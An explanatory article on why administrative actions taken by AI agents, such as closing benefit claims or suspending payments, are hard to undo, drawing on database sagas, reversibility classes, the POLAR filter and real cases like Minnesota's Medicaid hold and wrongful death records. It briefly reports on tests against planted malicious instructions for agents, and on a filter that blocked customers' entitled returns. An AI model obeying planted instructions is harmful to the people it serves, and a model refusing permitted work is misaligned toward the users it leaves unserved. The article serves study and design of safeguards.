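# Irreversibility of routine administrative actions taken by AI agents

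## What routine administrative actions are, and three senses in which they can be undone

An administrative action is a change to an official or customer record that grants, alters or ends an entitlement, an account or insurance cover. For example, a benefits office approves a claim for help with rent, an insurer cancels a policy after a missed premium, or a bank closes an account whose owner never answered a letter. Staff and software make very large numbers of these changes every day, most of them routine and correct, and organisations are now beginning to use AI agents for this work. Some of these actions are stops, which end or hold back a payment, an account or cover. A stop is wrongful when it affects someone who was still entitled. A clerk can usually correct the record of a wrongful stop in minutes, but that alone does not put things right for the person who went without the money.

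### How an agent works a case file

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a request to other software such as "close account 123". Ordinary software runs the request against the database and returns the result as text, which the model receives before it produces its next step. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents separately from chatbots because a person can review each of a chatbot's answers before acting on it, while an agent can act across several systems with nobody checking each step.

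In an invented case, a housing-benefit office uses an AI agent to handle incoming alerts. One claimant earns $1,000 a month according to the file, receives $600 in housing benefit on the 1st of each month and owes $900 in rent on the 3rd. Entitlement ends when monthly earnings exceed $1,800. On 20 March a data match arrives, which is a notice that two databases disagree. The tax authority's records put the claimant's income for the previous month at $2,000.

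The agent's first tool call fetches the claim. A second might fetch the payment history, and a third the details of the match. The agent compares the two income figures, checks them against the $1,800 limit, decides what to do and makes a final call that writes a new status, a date and a reason into the record. The earlier calls only read data, so they leave nothing to undo. The final call is the administrative action. In the software, it looks much like a change of phone number, since both specify a claim number, a field and a new value.

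The match could have several explanations. The claimant may have had a pay rise, the employer may have reported two months' wages in one, some back pay may have come through, or the tax authority may have mixed up two people with similar names. Suppose that 80 of every 100 such matches are right and the claimant is no longer entitled, and that the other 20 are wrong. Real matches can be ambiguous too. US states have had to compare their rolls for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, with one another since 2009. An analysis in HHS's *CMS Testimony on Combatting Medicare and Medicaid Fraud* (2026) found that an average of 1.2 million people a month were enrolled in two or more states during 2024. Such a match shows that someone is enrolled twice, but not which enrolment ought to end.

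The housing-benefit agent has four options. It can terminate the claim, which ends the entitlement, or suspend it, which withholds the entitlement until the question is settled. It can give notice and keep paying for a month. Or it can refer the case to a caseworker, whose review costs the office $40 in staff time and comes after a three-week wait.

| Option | What the agent writes on 20 March | The $600 due on 1 April | If the match is wrong |
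|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Claim closed from today | Stays with the office | The claimant must appeal or apply again |
| Suspend | Claim open, payments on hold | Stays with the office for now | The office releases the money once someone clears up the question |
| Give notice and keep paying | A letter, and an end date of 20 April | Goes out | The claimant has a month to send in payslips and misses no payment |
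| Pass to a caseworker | A note in the caseworker's queue | Goes out | The caseworker finds the mistake around 10 April, and the claimant misses no payment |

If the match is right, the notice and the caseworker each allow one $600 payment to someone who isn't entitled to it, and the office then has to try to recover the money.

### Three senses of "undone"

Suppose the agent terminates the claim, but the match was wrong, and a caseworker notices on 24 April. "Undoing" the termination could mean three things.

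The caseworker can reverse the entry with one tool call, which changes the status from "closed" back to "active". Anyone who then opens the file sees an active claim.

The office can reinstate the entitlement from the original date, which reversing the entry does not do on its own. If someone reactivates a claim on 24 April and dates the change that day, the claim still has a gap from 20 March, and the April payment falls within it. The office has to backdate its decision and pay the missing $600. A gap in insurance can cost far more. If an insurer cancels a policy on 1 March and reactivates it from 1 April, the customer has an active policy but no cover for a fire on 15 March.

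Restoration here means bringing everything the action affected back to its earlier state, including the claimant's circumstances. On 3 April the claimant was $600 short on rent, and borrowed, paid late, or had a bad conversation with the landlord. Receiving $600 at the end of the month does not undo any of that. Formal classes of reversibility for software actions apply most readily to the entry.

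On 30 December 2025, Minnesota's Department of Human Services withheld all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services while a new fraud check reviewed their claims. The check rejected about twenty claims in its first round, and payments began to resume in January, according to the Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026). Accessible Space, an assisted-living provider with other income, soon received most of what it was owed and remained stable. For the claims it paid, the department had reversed the entry, and the provider had received everything it was legally owed for that December care.

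AM Home Health Care, an agency in St Paul, was worse off. It could no longer guarantee wages, so some of its care assistants stopped coming to work, and its owner tried to look after clients in their place. Many of the agency's 45 clients depend on a carer to survive, though the hold had not changed their entitlement to care. The agency was still waiting for its money when the Reformer wrote, so even the financial effects had been only partly reversed. If every outstanding claim were later paid in full, the department's records would be in order and the agency would have all the money it was legally owed, but a client who had missed medication in January because nobody came would still have missed it.

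The hold was only a suspension, which is milder than a termination, but it still gave no protection. In Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, a suspension means withholding an approved payment before anyone has determined the amount of an overpayment, or until an investigation of alleged fraud ends, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026). The final decision remains open, so the suspension can still be reversed. But for someone who has to pay wages on Friday, a withheld payment can have the same effect as one that has ended. Medicare's rules partly recognise this. Officials can suspend payments without prior notice or a complete investigation, but they can also find good cause not to if a suspension would endanger patients by cutting off their access to care, according to Mondaq's *US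 Government Puts Fraud and Abuse Focus on Hospice Care in California*.

Minnesota later stopped payments to more than 3,000 of the roughly 5,500 providers it checked in a separate four-month screening, and had resumed most of those payments by June. Some providers told the radio station KAXE that the state had terminated them over small paperwork details; the director of a group home described the same cut-off as a suspension of billing "as if we were one of the fraudsters" (KAXE, *MN resumes payments to most Medicaid providers cut off in anti-fraud effort*, 2026).

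### How far AI has entered this work in 2026

Benefit administration already makes substantial use of AI, but mostly not to stop people's benefits. In the deployments below, AI flags cases, recommends action or contacts people, and officials make the decision.

Food assistance is one area where states are using AI. In March 2026 a Michigan official told state senators that the health department had begun using AI to review more cases in SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme (States Newsroom, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The tool looks for errors and inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. In three months it made 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, less than $9 a review (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, 2026). Nevada's system gives potential errors a risk score so that staff can start with the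 files most likely to contain errors, and West Virginia expects to have the same product fully running by early 2027. In effect, the AI recommends where to look, and officials in all three states maintain that caseworkers make the decisions.

The value of that assurance depends on what the caseworker does with a flag. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) cites a survey of forty-one policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, which found that the oversight often gives no meaningful control. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case wrongly. Its earlier system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years. According to Dedyaev, MiDAS was switched on by a single administrative decision that took nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse.

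States also have a financial reason to do more checking. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The main error rate leaves out people whom the state wrongly turned away. As one finance writer pointed out to Blake, this means a state could improve its figure while an eligible family goes without groceries. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, June 2026) reported advocates' warnings that there was little evidence of safeguards around these tools.

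The clearest example of an actual agent is the voice agent that Kern Family Health Care, a Californian health plan, uses to keep people covered. According to the California Health Care Foundation's *How AI-Powered Outreach Is Helping Californians Keep Their Medi-Cal Coverage*, the agent looks up a member's data, calls before the coverage lapses, explains what the renewal form needs, and asks whether the member's job or household has changed. It can also book an appointment, or hand the call to staff when it cannot answer a question. It only contacts members and schedules appointments. Only county officials determine eligibility, as KFF Health News notes in *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*.

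The plan's renewal rate in April 2026 was 94.9 percent. The foundation reports a rate of 96 percent for the first year, up from 38 percent before, but it has put $500,000 into the vendor, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the calls from that of everything else the plan did. Where this agent writes matters more for reversibility than these rates do. A mistaken entry in an appointment calendar is easy to fix if someone notices it before the coverage runs out.

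Payment suspensions in the federal health programmes come closest to a stop. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, uses software, including AI and machine learning, to check millions of claims a day for odd billing, and a team of analysts, investigators and lawyers works on what it flags. CMS's chief operating officer told a House subcommittee in March 2026, in testimony published by HHS, that the agency suspended $5.7 billion in suspected fraudulent Medicare payments in 2025. CMS's *Crushing Fraud* (2026) reports suspensions on 327 providers and suppliers in the first quarter of 2026. *CMS touts blocking $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments* (2026), published by Becker's, reports that an investigation of 600 laboratories led to 185 more suspensions.

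Here too, people decide whether to act on the AI's leads. Before suspending a provider for suspected fraud, officials must consult the inspector general and determine that there is a credible allegation. But by October the agency hoped to quadruple provider suspensions within six months, according to *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next six months, official says* (Robles, 2026). Unless the number of investigators grows to match, people will have less time for each determination.

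Minnesota is an example of how the role of automated recommendations can grow. Optum, the contractor for the state's fraud check, describes an "AI-enabled" process that sends the department a list of suspect providers every two weeks. State staff are supposed to review the list and decide what to do. For the next phase, *Minnesota Payment Integrity* (Optum, 2026) announces automated analytics, recommendations to suspend particular providers and an expanded workflow for suspensions. The department itself decided to impose the blanket hold of 30 December.

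None of these programmes has a language-model agent that ends a person's entitlement on its own authority, and there is little research on what would happen if one did. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found no study of an agent. They acknowledge that selecting papers by citations disadvantages recent work, but they also know of no evaluation that accurately measures how well agents do administrative tasks.

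### Rule-based automation and agents

Most knowledge of automated stops therefore comes from older kinds of software. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes out the decision logic, such as closing a claim if earnings exceed $1,800. Several US states run their benefit eligibility on such systems, where failures have typically come from wrongly coded rules. A risk-scoring model learns from past cases which files look suspicious, and outputs a number. An agent works from general training and instructions in ordinary language, and chooses its own next step. A faulty rule does widespread harm because it makes the same mistake in every file that meets its conditions, but a programmer can correct the line of code responsible. An agent may handle two nearly identical files differently, and there is no equivalent line of code to correct.

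Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the two best-known disasters of this kind, did not involve AI agents. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used rule-based automation, directed by officials, to raise debts against welfare recipients based on averaged income. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring model helped to pick out families, and officials stopped their payments and demanded money back. These cases don't show how often an agent would misread a data match, but they are good evidence of what happens after a payment is wrongly stopped, because a family that has lost its payment owes the same rent whether a rule, an official or a language model closed the claim.

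## How software judges whether an action can be undone

An AI agent should hesitate before closing a housing-benefit claim but not before correcting a phone number. To distinguish such actions, it needs information about what each tool call changes and what reversing that change would require. Three proposals from 2026 supply this information through tool descriptions that people write in advance. All three draw partly on database engineering from the 1980s, which faced the same problem with airline seat bookings.

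### Sagas and compensating actions

A database normally prevents half-finished work by treating a group of changes as all or nothing. While making the changes, it locks the records involved. If something fails, the database restores the old values before anyone else has used the new ones, so the reversal is exact. But some jobs take hours or days, and anyone else who needs the locked records has to wait.

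Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of short steps, each of which releases its records as soon as it finishes. They called the series a saga. Each step T comes with a compensating action C, a later action that makes good the step's effect. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step from T1 to Tn runs, or the system gives up after some step j and works its way back:

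T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

In their example, a customer books seats on several flights. If the system crashes after three of five bookings, it can cancel those three in reverse order.

A compensating action offsets an earlier change but doesn't necessarily return the database to its previous state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a transaction adds one, and six other people then book. Resetting the count to 40 would wipe out those six bookings, so the cancellation has to subtract one from the current count of 47, leaving 46. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software engineers, makes the same point and adds that the logic is hard to generalise because each application needs its own.

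Another weakness of sagas is that they release their records early, so other programs can read a result that the saga later cancels. If another department's software reads "closed" on 25 March and acts on it, the compensating action for the closure does not correct that second decision. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described an earlier design that would have corrected it, by recording which transactions had relied on which data and sending each correction to every later transaction that depended on it. The bookkeeping and expected slowness deterred most people, and a researcher at Newcastle showed that the record of these dependencies grows exponentially.

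The compensating action can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that if it contains a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor abandon it. Their fallback is to have a programmer fix the action by hand.

Some steps have no good compensating action. Gray called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and gave cash dispensers as an example. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by sending the bank a message asking it to stop payment.

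Gray's own example of compensation closely resembles the housing-benefit case. If someone is underpaid, another transaction pays the difference, just as the office would pay the claimant's missing $600 at the end of April. Gray also counted legal redress as a kind of compensating transaction, but it helps to distinguish the two. The $600 completes a payment the office owed, while damages for a lost tenancy put a monetary value on a loss that the late payment did not repair.

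### The cost that no planner can remove

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, carried these ideas over to AI agents. They consider a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. For instance, an agent planning an event has already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. For a benefits agent, the equivalent is a payslip that arrives after the claim has closed. How much the change costs depends on what the agent has already done, and Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

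- An *idempotent* action leaves the outside world as it was, like reading a file.
- A *reversible* action has an exact inverse, as deleting a file reverses creating it.
- A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a later action can bring about an acceptable state. The user can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
- An *irreversible* action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

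"Idempotent" is an unfortunate name because it normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. The paper's formula expresses this usual meaning. Closing a claim satisfies the formula because closing it again leaves it closed, even though the first closure changes the world, so the working definition is the one the paper gives in words.

An action already taken may conflict with the revised instructions. If it was idempotent, there is nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent can run the inverse action, which usually takes little effort. Whatever planner, prompt or model the agent uses, a compensable action leaves some unavoidable loss, and an irreversible one prevents the agent from fully meeting the new instructions.

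The proof is only a few lines long, since each case follows from the definition of its class, and it is better read as a clarification than as a discovery. It shows only that an agent cannot plan its way out of an irreversible mistake afterwards, and it doesn't measure how much harm results. A better agent might still close fewer claims wrongly in the first place. Zhai and colleagues therefore propose changing the tools, by adding calls that compensate for earlier actions, making actions reversible by default, or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job. The housing office could replace "close claim now" with "close claim in 30 days unless cancelled", which would help with every mistake that someone catches within that time.

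The experiments support the argument reasonably well. They compared ways of handling a user's change of mind, in 1,008 runs with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3. One method rolled back to just before the earliest conflicting step that was compensable or irreversible. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for the final result and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Restarting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. An agent that knew the user's final wishes from the beginning scored 3.79. When all the tools were idempotent or reversible, the rollback method came within 0.19 points of that agent. When the tools included compensable and irreversible ones, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77, although it did not widen steadily as their share rose.

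### Five classes and three conditions

An agent can use such classes only if somebody has assigned them to real tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out to do this in *Can You Undo It?*, with five classes and a program that looks up the class of each call before the call runs.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
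| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

Exact restoration has the strictest requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back on its own, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first requirement.

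The housing-benefit termination fails in this way. The log shows that the claim was active on 19 March, but the agent is allowed only to close the claim, not to reopen and backdate it, because that office requires the claimant to appeal or apply again. By 3 April, the landlord has also noticed that the rent is short.

The program classifies a call by its worst effect and assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI help, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 333 tools, or 62 percent, as having no effect. Of the 203 that do change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible, so more than half got the most severe label. The counts cover available tools, including some from GitHub and Stripe, and do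 not measure how often agents make irreversible calls.

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry's labels, while 67 were more severe and six were milder. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from AI suggestions.

The ratings mostly agreed at the ends of the scale but very little in the middle. Of the 34 tools labelled "no effect", 28 kept that label, as did 30 of the 34 labelled irreversible. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, and only one kept the label. Fifteen moved to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The reasons included different assumptions about whether someone outside might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. A benefit closure raises the same questions,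 so there is little reason to expect two careful people to label it alike.

Labels also lead to interruptions, because the agent must get a person's consent before some actions. Waghmare and Sufi counted how many of these pauses their system would have added to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added 1,904 pauses, or about 1.6 per run. A crude rule requiring consent before any action that writes data would have added 1,895. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a pause under their system.

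The system caught all 29 attacks that could be traced to an action, while the crude rule caught 18. In these attacks, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible data leaks. The classes did not reduce needless questions compared with "ask before every write". A replay also cannot show whether the people asked would have given good answers.

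### How an undo can erase later work

The obvious way to make an action restorable is to save a copy beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows this as long as the system confirms the copy before the call goes ahead. They then tested what happens when someone else works on the same material in the meantime.

In one test, an agent edited a text file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the second writer's change in all four versions of the test. A more cautious rule, which restores the copy only if nothing has changed since the agent's edit, left the file alone, so both edits remained. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the current file to separate the two edits, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's change. When both edits fell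 on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

The same thing happened with databases. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the experimenters then deleted the table. This returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also erased the row. A test that checked only for a return to the starting state would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

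The same thing can happen to a reopened benefit file. Suppose the agent saves a copy of the claim and closes it on 20 March. On 2 April the claimant reports a new bank account, and on 10 April a clerk records that the rent rose from $900 to $950. On 24 April the caseworker discovers that the match was wrong. Restoring the saved copy makes the claim active again but also brings back the old rent and the old bank account, so the missing $600 may go to an account that no longer exists.

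It is safer to change back only the fields the agent wrote, which are the status, the end date and the reason. Waghmare and Sufi tested something similar in a database, using a reverse update that ran only if the value was still the one the agent had left. The reverse update worked when a later change had affected a different row, but did nothing when someone had changed the same row, so the newer value was preserved.

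Doing nothing is sensible there, but leaves the problem unsolved. Suppose the claimant moved out on 15 April and a clerk changed the reason for closure from "income" to "moved away". The claim should now probably stay closed, but from 15 April, and the office still owes the April payment. No merge rule can derive this from the fields, so somebody has to read the file. The longer a wrongful stop lasts, the more such entries accumulate. Gray recalled an old bookkeeping rule that helps with this, which is never to alter the books but to note the error and add a correcting entry.

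The tests were small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undoing goes wrong. Changes also came one after another, which makes them easier to undo than the overlapping changes in a busy office.

### POLAR: a search for the way back

A program can search for a way to reverse a specific action instead of giving each tool a fixed class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that does this just before an agent makes a change. The filter takes the proposed calls, starting with the most recent, and looks for further calls that would reverse them. If it finds no good enough way to do so, it blocks the change.

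The search depends on a table that an expert writes by hand for each field of work. The expert can record that one tool is the exact inverse of another, that a tool can undo its own effect while some condition holds, or that one tool compensates for another at a stated loss, such as a cancellation fee. Tools that use something up for good, or that have an effect outside the system, score 0. An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the entry, which lies between 0 and 1. A compensating step scores

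*w* × (1 − loss)

and the whole route gets the score of its weakest step. The filter blocks anything below 0.80.

In the housing office, an expert might enter "reopen claim" as compensating for "close claim", with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the late payment. The route then scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the closure goes ahead. If the agent also proposes to email the landlord that the benefit has ended, the email scores 0 and so does the whole route, because the route takes the score of its weakest step. This is a sound precaution, since being able to reverse one call does not help with another that can't be reversed. But the 0.10 is the expert's estimate of what a late payment costs, and the search cannot adjust it for a claimant who is a week from eviction. The filter also neither tries the route nor simulates the state that the action would produce. Kang and colleagues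 describe the route as a hypothesis, without proof that recovery would succeed.

The tests of the filter simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They covered six small and mid-sized models, with 150 attempted runs for each pairing of model and domain. A run earns a reward when the agent completes the task properly. The table shows how adding the filter changed the average reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

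| Domain | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Eight of the eighteen pairs improved. The weaker models gained most on the airline tasks, while the two strongest did worse on those tasks and far worse in retail, with gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.46 to 0.21. According to the log of blocked calls, the filter mostly stopped returns, exchanges and cancellations in retail because it judged that they had outside effects. This may explain the drop, since customers are often entitled to request those actions.

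Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one variant, Kang and colleagues let the filter accept only exact inverses. The airline's table contains none, so the filter blocked nearly every change, yet the average reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A program that blocked every change might have done as well. Reward also measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody independently judged which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have hurt anyone.

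A benefits office would face the same trade-off. If every closure comes with a letter and every letter scores 0, the filter blocks all 100 closures in 100, including the 80 that are correct. Kang and colleagues also wrote a version that asks for confirmation instead of refusing, which seems better suited to this kind of work. They withheld its comparative results because their archived figures conflicted.

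### Estimates that an agent learns for itself

Someone has to write these labels and tables and keep them up to date. Earlier researchers in reinforcement learning hoped that an agent could instead learn from experience which actions are reversible. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, guided by a reward.

In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents both to do a task and to return to the start. While the agent worked on the task, the second skill provided a running estimate of whether it could still return. If the estimate fell too low, the agent stopped and went back. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to look at two moments from the same run and predict which came first. A broken vase always comes after a whole one, so the order is easy to predict and the change is probably irreversible. An open door may come before or after a closed one,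 which suggests that the agent can go back. Kang and colleagues note in their survey of this work that both methods treat reversibility as a matter of degree, whereas classical planning gave only a yes or no answer.

Neither method would be easy to use on benefit claims. Learning to return takes many attempts, including failed ones, and an office cannot practise on claimants. Guessing the order needs only past records, which an office has plenty of. But those records show claims going from active to closed and back again when people appeal or reapply, so a network trained on them could well classify a closure as easy to reverse. More training on the office's data would not account for the claimant's rent arrears, because those are recorded in the landlord's books.

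Both methods are now mainly of historical interest for agents that call tools. Learned methods continued for a while in robotics, where Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) trained a separate risk estimate to identify zones where a robot should start recovering. Related research penalises an agent for the options it destroys. But recent designs for language-model agents have largely returned to the saga. SagaLLM (2025) writes the compensating actions when it makes a plan. STRATUS (2026), which repairs cloud computing systems, records its actions so that an "undo agent" can reverse them. ACRFence (2026) records irreversible effects so that an agent restarted from a saved point does not repeat them.

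Written declarations have a clear advantage over learned estimates because a person can read them and object. Kang and colleagues chose hand-written tables for this reason, though they acknowledge that the entries can still be wrong.

### The four housing-benefit options under one scheme

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's five classes to the options the agent had on 20 March. It assumes that the agent may lift its own suspension and that the match was wrong. The class each option falls into depends heavily on what counts as part of the affected state.

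| Option | Counting only the office's file and payments | Counting the landlord as well |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate | R3: putting it right takes an appeal or a new claim | R4 if the claimant could lose the home |
| Suspend | R1 until 1 April, then R2, since the office can release the $600 late | R1 until 1 April, then R2 for a fixed late fee, or R4 if the claimant could lose the home |
| Give notice and keep paying | R1 or R4, depending on how one treats the letter | The same, since the rent arrives on time |
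| Pass to a caseworker | R1: the agent can delete the note | The same |

If the landlord is left out, a suspension is a mild step that the agent can take first and report later, but if the landlord is included, the agent should perhaps never take that step alone. Waghmare and Sufi's text partly supports both readings. Their classes cover an action's consequences as well as the record it leaves, and exact restoration requires that no outsider has acted on the change. But when outsiders merely happen to hear about a change, their convention is to judge it by how recoverable the change itself is. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible observer may assign a higher class.

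Whether the suspension can be undone also depends on the date. Until the payment run on 1 April, lifting it restores everything, and the landlord never learns of it. A day later, lifting it no longer undoes all the effects, even though the agent has done nothing more. A label attached to the tool's name cannot show this change, but an agent could work it out from the payment date and the rent date, which are both in the file.

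The notice letter is the gentlest way of ending a claim, yet it could get the most severe label. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, deliberately sending content to an outsider is irreversible, because the recipient can't unread it. The option is irreversible if the letter counts as such a message, but fully restorable if the letter counts as incidental to setting an end date. Zhai and colleagues would call it compensable, since their example of that class is an email followed by a correction. POLAR's guide for experts goes further and lists handing a case to a human among the outside effects that score 0. Applied strictly, that would stop the agent from referring the claim to the caseworker.

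A claimant who gets a mistaken letter worries for an evening and has to provide some payslips. Waghmare and Sufi state explicitly that their classes do not replace a judgement of severity. Here, the claimant can't unread the letter, but it does little harm because they still have the $600 to pay the rent on 3 April.

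## How one record change spreads, and what losing support does to people

Closing a housing-benefit claim can set off a cascade of further decisions and events in other records and in the claimant's life. The cascade can spread by two routes. On the copying route, another organisation's software reads the changed record and acts on it, as when a council ends a tax discount because the benefits file is marked "closed". On the deadline route, this happens even if nobody else sees the record, because the claimant lacks money or cover when rent, a prescription or a debt payment falls due. The shortfall leads to a legal or medical event, such as an eviction case or a missed dose of medicine.

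In principle somebody can find and correct every copy of an error, but that does not help with a missed dose.

### People wrongly recorded as dead

US death records are the clearest example of the copying route. The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits, and keeps a register of everyone who has a Social Security number. When a date of death is added to the register, the agency stops that person's benefits. It also copies the deaths into a file for other organisations, as the Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) explains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Death Data*, the death records prevent more than $50 million in improper payments every month.

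The agency does not always ask for proof of a death. About 70 percent of reports come from the states through an electronic system, which checks the name and number against the register before it records a death. For the rest, staff may accept the word of a relative or, if the person receives no benefits, of another government office.

In the board's hypothetical example, an employee at CMS, the Medicare agency, misreads the date of Mary's recent discharge from hospital as the date of her death. CMS passes this on to the Social Security Administration, which posts the death without proof and suspends her benefits. The board says staff should obtain proof before posting another agency's report about someone on benefits, so the example assumes a second lapse. The entry then spreads beyond the Social Security Administration.

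| Who receives the entry | What may follow | What Mary has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The Social Security Administration's payment system | Her benefits stop | Visit a local office and prove who she is |
| Other federal and state agencies | They stop their own payments or delay a tax refund | Show them an official letter saying that she is alive |
| Banks and lenders | They close her account or refuse her credit | Show them the letter |
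| Employers and identity-checking companies | She fails a check or struggles to get a job | Show them the letter |

Government agencies can get the data directly, while companies use a more limited version that the Commerce Department distributes. These users sign an agreement meant to protect living people from wrong entries, but the board found that some do not follow it.

Once someone discovers the mistake, the agency can correct its own register fairly quickly. Staff delete the death entry, which also removes it from the shared file, and update the payment record. They give Mary the letter because correcting the file doesn't reopen a bank account. In a 2025 statement quoted by CBS News, the agency acknowledged that restoring benefits can be a long and difficult process and that a wrong report can be "devastating" to a family.

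Other effects cannot be corrected, because deleting an entry from the file does not remove it from the copies that strangers have already downloaded. Between January 2004 and April 2010, the agency deleted about 83,000 death entries. By publishing the file, it had exposed the personal data of at least 35,000 living people, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up on Personally Identifiable Information Made Available to the Public* (2021).

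Such errors are rare but steady. The agency posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, to be wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The auditors also randomly sampled 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries wrongly recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024. Staff had followed the rules in 95 cases. In 78, they had corrected the death entry without properly documenting why it was added or removed. In the remaining two, they had corrected the entry but had not updated the payment record to restart benefits. That rate would mean about 280 people in the whole group, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

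The missing notes matter because an error can recur. CMS's records may still list Mary as dead, and staff who receive a second report about her would have nothing on file to warn them. The board mentions one state or local registry that repeatedly sent the same wrong reports, which led to 254 corrections in 2016.

In 2025 US officials began to use this cascade deliberately. A press report quoted by the blog Social Security News (2025) described an effort to add living people to the death file, which would take away a form of identity they need to earn and spend money. This could work only because so many organisations act on the file without checking with the person.

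### A stolen car in the Dutch registers

Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, distinguish two burdens that an official error places on a citizen. The burden of correction is the effort of getting the error fixed, which for Mary means an office visit and a round of letters. The burden of consequence is the harm the error does, such as lost access to benefits or services, and for Mary it includes the missing benefits and the closed account. Widlak and Peeters argue that the problem is especially serious where organisations share data.

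In 1998 a car belonging to a Dutch woman, known publicly as Saskia, disappeared. She reported the theft, but because of a police registration error the car stayed in her name. A registered owner has to insure a car, pay road tax on it and have it inspected, and Saskia could not take a stolen car to an inspection. The fines agency and the tax office pursued her for years with fines and bailiffs. Two members of parliament, Alkaya and van Dijk (2018), asked in written questions, *Vragen van leden Alkaya en Jasper van Dijk*, why the vehicle authority had not taken the car out of her name until 2011. Alkaya told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that Saskia had run up enormous debts and at one point had no heating.

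The matter was still unresolved nine years after the register was corrected and 22 years after the theft. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the government confirmed that the Rotterdam police had admitted their mistake, because nobody could establish that they had told Saskia that the car had turned up. It also reported that a last attempt at a solution had failed.

The later decisions in this cascade may have been made carefully. A tax office bills the owner named in the register, and a fines agency fines an owner without insurance. Anyone who checked those decisions against the register would have found them correct. The Kafkabrigade (2021), a Dutch foundation that investigates bureaucratic dead ends, told the Dutch Senate that when one organisation records the facts and another decides, neither can take full responsibility for the decision.

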